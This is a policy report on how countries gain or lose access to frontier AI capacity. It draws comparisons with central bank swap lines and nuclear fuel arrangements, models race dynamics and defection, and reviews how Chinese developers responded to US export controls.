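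By the end of October 2008, 14 central banks had swap lines with the Fed, including those of Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea. Borrowing peaked at nearly $600 billion that December, according to Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break with the past* (2026). In 2013 the Fed made five of the lines permanent, and in March 2020 it temporarily reopened the other nine. It also created the FIMA facility, which lends dollars to other central banks against US government bonds.

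| Form of access | Who can use it | Limit | What the borrower provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent swap lines | Canada, the euro area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom | None | Its own currency |
| Temporary swap lines | Nine other central banks, in 2008–10 and 2020–21 | $30 billion or $60 billion each in 2020 | Its own currency |
| FIMA | Approved central banks with accounts at the New York Fed | $60 billion each | US government bonds |

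FIMA is much less generous than a swap line because it helps only countries that already have dollar savings. A central bank with $20 billion in US bonds, for example, can use it to turn them into cash without selling them. The Fed had its own reasons to create FIMA, since foreign investors sold about $150 billion of US government bonds in March 2020, which added to the strain on the American bond market, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank.

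*Selective Swap Arrangements and the Global Financial Crisis* (Aizenman and Pasricha, 2010) examined why the Fed chose Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea for swap lines in 2008 over other emerging economies. The amount of money American banks had at stake in a country best explained the choice. The swap lines strengthened the four currencies in the short run but had much less effect on the extra interest investors demanded for lending to those countries.

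Swap lines had a clearer effect on what banks paid to borrow dollars. If a Frankfurt bank can always get dollars through the ECB at a known rate, it has no reason to pay a private lender much more. Bahaj and Reis tested this in *Central Bank Swap Lines* (2022), using a change in November 2011, when the Fed cut its charge from 1 percentage point above a benchmark rate to half a point. If the benchmark was 0.1%, a bank's fallback rate dropped from 1.1% to 0.6%. They compared currencies whose central banks had access with currencies whose central banks did not, and found that the lines capped the cost of borrowing dollars. Because private lenders know that banks could draw on a line, it can help even banks that never do.

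A guaranteed right to buy tokens at a fixed price could protect a country in the same way during an AI shortage. But it would work only if the supplier kept enough capacity free to honour it, whereas the Fed can create the dollars.

### New lines for political allies

In October 2025 the US Treasury gave Argentina a $20 billion swap line from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the Treasury, not the Fed, controls. Apart from a long-standing arrangement with Mexico, this was the fund's first new lending to a foreign government since 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury’s Exchange Stabilization Fund*. Argentina drew $2.5 billion and repaid it in December.

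Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Argentina a systemically important ally. Its president, Javier Milei, had moved the country's foreign policy closer to Washington's and faced midterm elections that month. Some members of Congress objected that the swap line seemed meant to influence the vote. In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2025), lawmakers also complained that the Treasury had not shown them the terms. An IMF member can work out its normal borrowing limit from a public table, but Argentina's swap line, like the Gulf chip deals, followed no published formula.

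Several Gulf and Asian allies asked for dollar swap lines in April 2026, during the Iran war. Bessent argued that new lines would strengthen the dollar's international role and help counter alternative payment systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Casts Potential New Swap Lines as Boost to Dollar’s Role* (2026). He also pointed out that many applicants held more dollars than some countries with permanent lines, Pakistan Today (2026) reported. By that account, the strongest candidates were countries that could already manage without a line.

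The United Arab Emirates wanted permanent access on the same terms as the five top-tier central banks. Its trade minister called this "an elite matter" and not a bailout, but there was still no deal in June, according to Fortune (2026). The Treasury's fund has only about $218 billion, so a line from the Treasury would be worth less than one from the Fed.

In August Bessent asked the Fed to raise FIMA's $60 billion limit for Japan, which wanted dollars to support the yen. The Fed's chair, its vice chair and the president of the New York Fed make that decision. *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 2026) objected that a higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control over the Fed's balance sheet, for a purpose the facility was not designed to serve. Mahmood's opinion piece that month, *Swap lines as diplomatic currency* (2026), contrasted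 Washington's help for Japan with its response to the Emirates, which had repeatedly asked for a swap line.

Even foreign central banks with access to swap lines have wondered whether the Fed will keep its promises under new leadership, according to Brookings. The Fed can end any line, including a permanent one. Kevin Warsh, who became chair in May 2026, had told senators that the Fed need not be strictly independent of the government in international finance.

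### What the others relied on

Many countries without a swap line hold large dollar reserves, which they can use without anybody's permission. These reserves are expensive to keep. A government that borrows at 7% and holds $50 billion in US bonds paying 4% loses $1.5 billion a year. Reserves can also run down quickly. South Korea's fell from $264 billion in March 2008 to about $200 billion in November, and it still needed the Fed's help to calm the markets.

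Japan has about $1 trillion in reserves, most of it in US government bonds. Selling many of them at once would probably raise American borrowing costs, so Washington would rather lend Japan dollars against them. Japan's large reserves therefore give it some bargaining power as well as savings. A country that owned many chips might gain a similar advantage, although chips lose value much faster than bonds.

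China, Japan, South Korea and the Southeast Asian countries pool reserves through the $240 billion Chiang Mai Initiative, but no member drew on it during the 2020 crisis. One reason is that a member can borrow only 40% of its maximum (30% in 2020) unless it also has an IMF programme, which many Asian governments have wanted to avoid since the 1997 crisis. In November 2026 the group added a facility for emergencies such as natural disasters and pandemics (Thomson 2026, *Asean+3 expands access to mutual swap line*). A regional pool is also weakest when a shock hits all its members at once, as a worldwide shortage of AI capacity would.

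China has become the main alternative lender. In a 2026 survey of central banks, swap lines with China outnumbered those with the ECB three to one, and one respondent complained of limited access to dollars (Central Banking's *Swap lines with PBoC outnumber those with ECB by factor of three* (2026)). According to the Council on Foreign Relations, 17 countries have drawn on their Chinese lines, 13 of them to bolster their reserves.

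These lines gave governments in serious trouble money that the Fed would not have lent them, but the money was expensive. *China as an International Lender of Last Resort* (Horn, Parks, Reinhart and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese rescue loans carried an average interest rate of about 5%, compared with 2% for a typical IMF loan. Most drawings were also in Chinese currency, which is less useful than dollars for paying other creditors.

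A swap line with China need not rule out one with the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that Argentina had an $18 billion line with China when the US Treasury came to its aid, and that Milei denied Washington had asked him to give it up. Competition may now be making suppliers more generous, because a country with a better outside option can ask its supplier for more. The ECB is reviewing its own lines, and an official said it was well aware that they can encourage wider use of the euro (Koroes (2026), in *ECB to review swap line framework over coming months*).

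### Formulas and discretion in an AI shortage

A formula's main strength is that a country knows its share before the shortage begins. A ministry could plan which hospital systems to run on a guaranteed number of tokens, and a supplier could not quietly reduce that number because of a quarrel. But the size of each share depends heavily on the formula's inputs. If suppliers set aside 1% of the 6 billion output tokens a second that Epoch AI estimated, IMF quota shares would give Uganda about 45,000 tokens a second, while equal shares per person would give it almost eight times as many.

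A formula is also hard to correct. The IMF has argued for more than a decade over shares in a world economy that grows by about 3% a year, whereas the supply of inference more than triples each year. An AI agreement could avoid some of this by recalculating shares every year without a new vote. It would also need a trigger that no single member could block, or the largest supplier could delay the scheme as the United States delayed the SDR issue.

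Discretion works better when nobody has foreseen the emergency. The Fed could decide within days whom to lend to and how much, and could concentrate on the places where a failure would do the most damage. An AI supplier with the same freedom could move capacity overnight to an ally whose power grid was under cyberattack. But it would probably favour countries whose problems could spread to its own economy, as the Fed did, and a poor country with few links to American companies would come last.

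The Fed's record probably makes discretion look more generous than it would be for AI. The Fed could lend dollars to the European Central Bank without leaving American banks with fewer, and it was repaid with interest. A developer short of chips would have to take capacity from other customers. A borrowing government could promise to repay the chip time later, but that time would be worth less if supply kept growing and rents fell. The Fed left most countries off its list even though lending cost it almost nothing, and an AI supplier would have stronger reasons to keep its list short.

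## When does limited access give a country reason to race or defect?

A country has reason to leave an access scheme when its best alternative is worth more than the access it expects to get. The value of that access depends partly on the size of the country's share, but the risk of a cut-off and the damage it would cause can matter more.

### A model of staying and leaving

Suppose a country looks ten years ahead and compares two totals:

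value of staying = 10 × (*A* − *q* × *K*)

value of leaving = *p* × *B* × (10 − *t*) − *C* − *L*

*A* is the value to a country of one year of access. *q* is the chance in any year that the supplier cuts the country off, and *K* is the loss from one cut-off, including the disruption to hospitals and companies that relied on the service. If the country leaves, it spends *C* on building its own capacity, which takes *t* years and succeeds with probability *p*. If it succeeds, that capacity is worth *B* a year. *L* is the penalty for leaving, such as sanctions or lost trade.

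*A* and *B* measure only the advantage over open-weight models, which the country can run either way. If that advantage disappeared, neither access nor a national programme would be worth much.

The table applies the model to three imaginary countries, with amounts in billions of dollars. It assumes that a cut-off costs as much as four years of access. For the excluded rival, "staying" means accepting its exclusion and "leaving" means racing.

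| | Trusted ally | Middle-tier country | Excluded rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of access, *A* | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Yearly chance of a cut-off, *q* | 5% | 15% | – |
| Cost of a cut-off, *K* | 80 | 16 | – |
| **Value of staying** | **160** | **16** | **0** |
| Chance of success, *p* | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Yearly value of own capacity, *B* | 20 | 4 | 60 |
| Years to build, *t* | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Cost of building, *C* | 30 | 6 | 150 |
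| Penalty for leaving, *L* | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| **Value of leaving** | **20** | **4** | **66** |

Staying is much better for the ally. Even if building were free and certain to succeed, leaving would be worth only 110, because the ally would go four years without frontier models. But leaving becomes the better choice once the yearly chance of a cut-off passes 22.5%.

An ally has reason to build a backup, while keeping its access, at a much lower risk of a cut-off than would make it leave. Suppose a small data centre costs $10 billion, takes two years to build and halves the damage from a cut-off. At a 5% risk, it saves $2 billion a year for eight years, or $16 billion. It pays for itself at any risk above about 3%. Halving the damage also raises the risk the ally would accept before leaving, to 45%. A supplier that wants to keep its allies may therefore do better to tolerate modest backups than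 to discourage them.

The most likely change for the middle-tier country is an offer from another supplier. If that supplier provides a nearly finished data centre, the cost of leaving might fall to $2 billion, the wait to two years and the risk of failure to 20%. Leaving would then be worth 19.6, compared with 16 for staying. The first supplier could win the country back by reducing the risk of a cut-off from 15% to 10%, which would raise the value of staying to 24 without any extra chips. If it only increased the country's share, the increase would have to be more than a fifth.

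The rival races because it has no access to lose. It also values having its own capacity more than the ally does, because it fears falling behind militarily. Export controls could stop it by lowering its chance of success to 40% or by delaying it two more years, since either would make the expected value of racing negative. An offer of access could also stop it, but at a 15% risk of a cut-off, the access would have to be worth more than $16.5 billion a year. If the rival put the risk at 25% or higher, no amount of access would be enough, because the expected damage from a cut-off would at least equal the benefit of access.

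These thresholds depend heavily on *K*. If the ally would lose only one year of access in a cut-off, it would stay until the risk reached 90%. The model also treats each country as one decision-maker who knows the odds and acts alone. In practice, a ministry may want independence while the country's banks want the best AI model, and several allies that leave together can split the cost of building.

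### The supplier's temptation

A country cannot observe *q*, but it can look at what the supplier would gain by breaking its promise. Game theorists analyse this as a repeated game, in which the two sides deal with each other every year and a broken promise ends the cooperation. The supplier does better by keeping its word if

*d* ≥ (*G* − *H*) / (*G* − *N*)

*H* is what the supplier gets each year from honouring the deal. *G* is what it gets in the year it breaks the deal, and *N* is what it gets each year after that, with no deal. *d*, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how much it values next year's gains compared with this year's. A government that may lose the next election, or that expects the deal to end soon anyway, has a low *d*.

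Suppose honouring the deal is worth 10 a year to a supplier, and having no deal is worth 6. In an ordinary year, the supplier could get 12 by selling the promised capacity to someone else, so it honours the deal if its *d* is at least 0.33. In a shortage, the capacity might bring 16, which raises the minimum *d* to 0.6. In a severe shortage, it might bring 26, which raises the minimum to 0.8. A supplier with a *d* of 0.7 would therefore break the deal only in a severe shortage. If the ally in the table expected a severe shortage once every four years, its *q* would be 25%, enough to make it leave.

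The recipient can strengthen the supplier's promise by making the supplier lose more if it breaks it. If the recipient could also withhold chipmaking equipment or cut power to the supplier's data centre, *N* might fall from 6 to 2. The minimum *d* in a severe shortage would then be 0.67, and the same supplier would keep its promise.

A country with no outside option is in a weak position because it will come back even after the supplier commits a breach. *N* is therefore almost as high as *H*, and the supplier risks little by breaching. A better outside option makes a country more likely to leave, but it also gives the supplier a reason not to drive it away.

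Hidden breaches are harder to prevent. A supplier might slow the service down instead of stopping it, and the country might take two years to be sure. The supplier would then keep its promise only if *d*², rather than *d*, reached the minimum. If *d* is 0.7, *d*² is 0.49, so the supplier would break its promise even in the milder shortage, when it would otherwise have kept it.

### Power over a network

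Suppliers may also cut off access to put pressure on a country, even when they have capacity to spare. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how states use control of economic networks this way. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) uses the term for a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

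Businesses tend to build networks around a few central hubs because this is efficient. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state also needs laws and agencies that let it use its authority. When Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States could collect vast amounts of internet data through American companies but had no comparable legal means of cutting other countries off the internet.

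The main case is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In the 1970s, the New York bank that later became Citibank was developing its own messaging system. European banks and its American competitors feared depending on that system, so they built SWIFT together. By 2016, SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and had become a chokepoint itself, which governments were using to enforce sanctions.

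Farrell and Newman expect countries to stay in such a network only while they gain more from it than they lose, which is the comparison in the participation model. Using a chokepoint against one country can raise *q* for the rest. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, with penalties that also applied to foreign companies, European officials began looking for ways to finance trade outside the American system. Farrell and Newman consider allies the most dangerous defectors because they control other hubs or could credibly build them. An initial American decision to cut off the Chinese company ZTE from its suppliers also seems to have made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

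Frontier AI can be used both to monitor other countries and to cut off their access. A company that runs a model for foreign ministries may be able to see their requests, and the June 2026 order used export law as a chokepoint. But banks depend on SWIFT partly because other banks use it, whereas a hospital can change AI models without waiting for other hospitals. An AI chokepoint is therefore only as strong as the advantage of frontier models over the alternatives. Farrell and Newman give the oil market as an example of where the chokepoint strategy fails, because it has many sellers and no single point of control. The AI market would resemble it if good open-weight models were available and chips were plentiful.

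In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy call the opposite case "Chokepoint World", where progress is fast, the premium is large, and Washington has the incentive and the means to restrict the best systems. They advise middle powers to find positions in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. This amounts to lowering *N* in the repeated game.

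### What a race does to safety

A country that leaves an allocation agreement may build only enough AI capacity for its own hospitals and ministries, or it could try to reach the frontier first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race affects the competitors' caution.

"Racing to the Precipice" models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is called enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

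Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, a loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

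*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If *e* falls to 0.5, both teams choose full safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
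| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In all these cases, the race is more dangerous with more teams, and it is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At an enmity of 0.5, the race is safer when all teams know everyone's capabilities than when each knows only its own. When all capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it takes few precautions when its lead is narrow.

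The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race with one prize, while real developers release new models every few months and can change course between them. The model also assumes that a leader uses its lead to be careful, but a real leader might use it to get further ahead.

Later models changed other assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe teams pay an extra cost and move more slowly, and the risk falls only on the team that took it. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race with many rounds, in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed and a team that skips safety risks being found out and losing its share. If skipping safety doubles a team's speed, it gets two-thirds of the market against a safe competitor instead of half. A 25% chance of being found out cancels that advantage, leaving aside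 the cost of safety and any disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* has no such inspector. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), all firms share the danger, and a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a delay. That delay would weaken an agreement to slow down, just as a hidden breach weakens a promise of access.

Another dispute is about what countries want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to race whatever the other does, so only penalties can stop it. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes Katzke, Futerman and Young's argument that the race is a trust dilemma because racing raises the risk of both great-power war and losing control of AI. In the paper's own model, the leader may be able to accept a pause, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch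 up.

Officials may not see it as a trust dilemma, though. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such officials would have an *e* close to 1.

### When sharing calms a race and when it feeds one

Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology as one way to reduce enmity. But sharing can also backfire under their formula for the leader's safety, Δ/*e*, where Δ is the leader's lead and *e* is enmity. If the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, safety is 0.5.

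- The leader guarantees its rival the use of its finished models. Losing is now less terrible, so enmity falls to 0.5. The lead stays the same, and safety rises to 0.8.
- The leader instead supplies chips on which the rival can train frontier models. Enmity again falls to 0.5, but the lead shrinks to 0.2. Safety drops to 0.4, lower than with no sharing at all.

Sharing makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Export controls help if they widen the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

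This favours sharing inference over sharing training clusters, but inference can also help a rival develop its own AI. The rival can use it to write code for AI research, or to copy some of a model's ability by distillation. A country that promises to share only finished models therefore still gives away some of its lead.

An agreement to share the winner's prize is easiest to make early, before any team knows who will win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a race model to study such an agreement. With two teams and public capabilities, reducing enmity (how much worse off a team is if its rival wins) from 1 to 0.5 raises each team's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.44. Both teams gain as long as neither knows who will win. Once one is clearly ahead, it knows that it will be the one giving up part of the prize.

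### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known case of access in return for restraint. Most of its members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

In the participation model, civil nuclear help raises the value of staying and the penalty for leaving, since a country that breaks the rules may lose its fuel supply. But reactors and trained scientists also make a bomb quicker to build and more likely to work. Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger.

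*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially when they also faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the odds. A separate Fuhrmann study found that suppliers helped allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. This makes the first result harder to interpret, because a country with a powerful enemy has its own reasons to want a bomb.

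Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) counted power reactors instead of agreements. It found that 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons.

| | No energy programme | Energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, also counting reactors under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |
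| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |

The second row seems to support Fuhrmann, but the difference that remained after Miller controlled for wealth and industry could easily be due to chance. An energy programme then raised the odds of seeking a bomb by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by seven. His evidence is limited because few countries have tried to build a bomb. If he had classed North Korea as having an energy programme, the success rates in the last row would have been 29% and 50%.

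Miller argues that reactors might restrain a country because they attract inspectors and spies and make sanctions more painful. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In the 1970s the United States wholly or partly blocked exports of sensitive fuel technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or secured tighter safeguards on them. Countries that wanted to avoid attention could work in secret without a power programme, as Israel and North Korea did.

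The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor, so they could gain knowledge without becoming dependent on foreign fuel. For AI, this suggests that a supplier keeps more influence by providing a service that needs constant renewal, such as inference on its own machines, than by handing over skills and equipment once.

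Offering access could also reward the wrong behaviour. Spaniel (2019) argues in *Do Nuclear Agreements Work?* that when a country could plausibly build a bomb, its opponents have reason to offer concessions so that it holds back. A country might then start a frontier AI programme mainly to win concessions for stopping it, while countries too poor to make such a threat would get nothing.

### A fuel bank that nobody has used

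A country that imports reactor fuel may worry that suppliers will cut it off for political reasons. If it enriches its own uranium instead, it also gains the means to make material for bombs. In October 2019, the IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan to protect importers against such cutoffs. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which could power a large city for three years. Russia and the United States keep reserves of their own.

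A country can buy from the nuclear fuel bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel any other way. It must also have a full inspection agreement with the IAEA and no unresolved inspection issues before the agency's board. These conditions protect the bank from misuse, but they exclude a country in a dispute with inspectors, which may be the country most afraid of losing its supply.

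The plant that hosts the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank said no country had asked for fuel since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The bank could still be useful, since insurance can reassure people who never make a claim. But the commercial market has kept supplying fuel, so nobody knows whether the bank would deliver in a political crisis or whether it has persuaded any country not to enrich uranium.

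The New York Times' *Kazakhstan to host international uranium fuel bank* (2015) reported that Sam Nunn, whose organisation promoted the bank, presented it as an alternative to the path Iran had taken. Iran was already enriching uranium by then, so its programme is not a fair test of whether the bank discourages enrichment. Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Kazakhstan said it was willing to store Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium if Tehran and Washington reached a deal.

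An AI version of the fuel bank would have to respond much faster. A reactor can usually run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, which gives a government time to apply to the bank. When a supplier withdraws an AI model, the service stops the same day. The AI reserve would also need permission to run a comparable model, and the government that ordered the cut-off might be able to withhold that permission.

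## What have countries with limited or uncertain access done?

American export controls restrict Chinese developers more than anyone else in the market. These developers have responded by using Chinese chips alongside American technology that they smuggled, rented abroad or copied. US allies and middle powers have mostly kept buying from American companies while building some capacity at home. Many of these efforts began before the restrictions that seem to explain them, so it is often unclear what the restrictions changed.

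### How Chinese developers kept themselves supplied

Huawei and Alibaba design AI chips, and the Chinese government has been blocking imports from Nvidia and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. But domestic supply is still small. Nvidia's chips will provide more than 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei's this year, according to Parekh's 29 November newsletter, which summarises reporting by The Information and The New York Times.

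Smuggled Nvidia chips made up some of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that they provided perhaps a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. American officials cracked down on smuggling about a year ago, and Chinese developers then turned to data centres abroad, where they could still rent Nvidia chips legally. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power this way and relied on it to train Kimi K3, which it released in July 2026. When the US restricted such rentals in November, Moonshot dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. This is fairly good evidence that each restriction changed where Chinese developers looked for chips, but not that it reduced their demand.

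Distillation let Chinese companies skip some of the expensive work of training, which gave them some of the benefit of American chips without the chips. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's allegations against four of these companies. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Many of the requests passed through relays that hid their origin.

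Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba, alleges that Alibaba-linked operators used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts over 45 days. By its counts, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily match, so no single account would have stood out.

Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. Chinese researchers say the newest American models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts and leave a statistical fingerprint in their text.

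### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates of the lag run from about two months to nine, depending on the tests and on who chose them.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured it by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability *θ* and a task has difficulty *δ*, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

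CAISI estimated model ability and task difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then looked for when the best American models had the same ability as China's DeepSeek V4 Pro. On its scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

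Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that Britain's AI Security Institute had made a similar comparison for cyberattack skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives another comparison for October. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so these comparisons are also evidence about China's lag.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
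|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | The best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 2 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | The same model, with some private tests | 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Open-weight and closed models at cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models at cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
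| DeepSeek researchers, October 2026 | The best Chinese and American models | 3 to 6 months, or 9 if distillation stops completely |

DeepSeek and CAISI got very different results for the same model, partly because CAISI used tests that developers could not see in advance. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, likewise found that open models trailed by 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions can leak into its training data.

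The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the task. By one index, Kimi K3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it came out. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who concluded that China had caught up. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American institutes, found the model well behind at hacking. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests of exploit writing, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so in about 20.

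Another widely quoted figure, from Bloomberg's research arm, is that Chinese models trail by only 3%, down from 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May, as 金融界's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reported. On one public benchmark, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, compared with 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. A percentage like this is a poor measure of how far behind in time a model is, because once models can answer the easy questions, a gap of two points may take months to close.

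All these measurements predate the November rule on renting chips abroad. Later evidence comes from companies' expectations. Moonshot thinks the time between its major releases could double from six months to a year or more if it loses foreign computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of American safeguards against distillation. The new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. The nine-month estimate from DeepSeek's researchers covers only distillation, so losing rented chips as well could put Chinese models further behind than that.

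### Did the controls slow China or make it more self-reliant?

The best evidence that export controls slowed China comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek blamed a lack of computing power when it rationed free users. Moonshot used foreign data centres to get access to chips it could not buy, then expected long delays when it might lose that access. These developers know the business, but a company hoping for subsidies or looser rules has reason to stress its difficulties. Z.AI's delay is weaker evidence about export controls because American companies, not the US government, introduced the safeguards against distillation.

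Supporters of the other reading point to the progress Chinese companies have made with less. Bloomberg attributes part of the narrowing gap to researchers adapting their models to Chinese chips. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. The German broadcaster DW reports that chip curbs led Chinese companies to concentrate on open models built with "good enough" technology. Because of the controls, Huawei also gained customers who might otherwise have bought Nvidia's chips.

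However, the gap narrowed while Chinese companies were still renting American chips and, if Anthropic is right, training on American models' answers. The smaller gap is therefore poor evidence of self-reliance. China also wanted its own chips before the controls began. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad American restrictions on AI chips. Beijing's block on Nvidia imports now also pushes companies towards Huawei, regardless of what Washington allows.

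Export controls may have both delayed Chinese models by months and sped up Chinese chipmaking over years. The evidence for the delay is stronger because it comes from specific companies and projects, while the evidence for faster chipmaking is mostly that Huawei grew while the controls were in force.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other routes. The recent crackdowns will test how large each part is. If the lag grows well beyond six months during 2027, Chinese developers had depended heavily on American technology. If it stays at three to six months, most of their ability was probably home-grown, unless they had found new ways around the rules.

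Even then, a wider gap would not show whether the restrictions on distillation or those on rented chips mattered more, because they came within three months of each other. A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips, without outputs from American models, would be much clearer evidence of self-reliance. To show that controls had caused this self-reliance, researchers would also need to find that Chinese production of AI chips had grown faster than production of ordinary chips, which Beijing also subsidised but Washington restricted less.

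### What allies and middle powers did after June

The June 2026 order came less than two weeks after Anthropic extended Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries. French and German intelligence agencies reportedly now work with European AI companies in response. It is unclear how much new money governments have committed because of the order. Any data centres started in response would not have been finished by early December, less than six months later, because they take about two to three and a half years to build.

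Many of the large national projects are older than the June order. Leicht's 2025 essay *Datacenter Delusions* already described the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", large clusters in South Korea and Britain's attempts to build more data centres. A government may mention the order when it announces the next stage of such a project, but that does not mean the order caused it.

Other countries had chosen closer ties with American companies. Google committed $15 billion to India in 2025, and OpenAI proposed a $25 billion complex in Argentina. The UAE went furthest by tying its AI plans to Washington's. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper by the British think tank Chatham House, treats such alignment as one of four strategies. Chatham House judged that it could be the most rational choice for some states, but warned in February that a junior partner has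 little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change, as Washington's did four months later.

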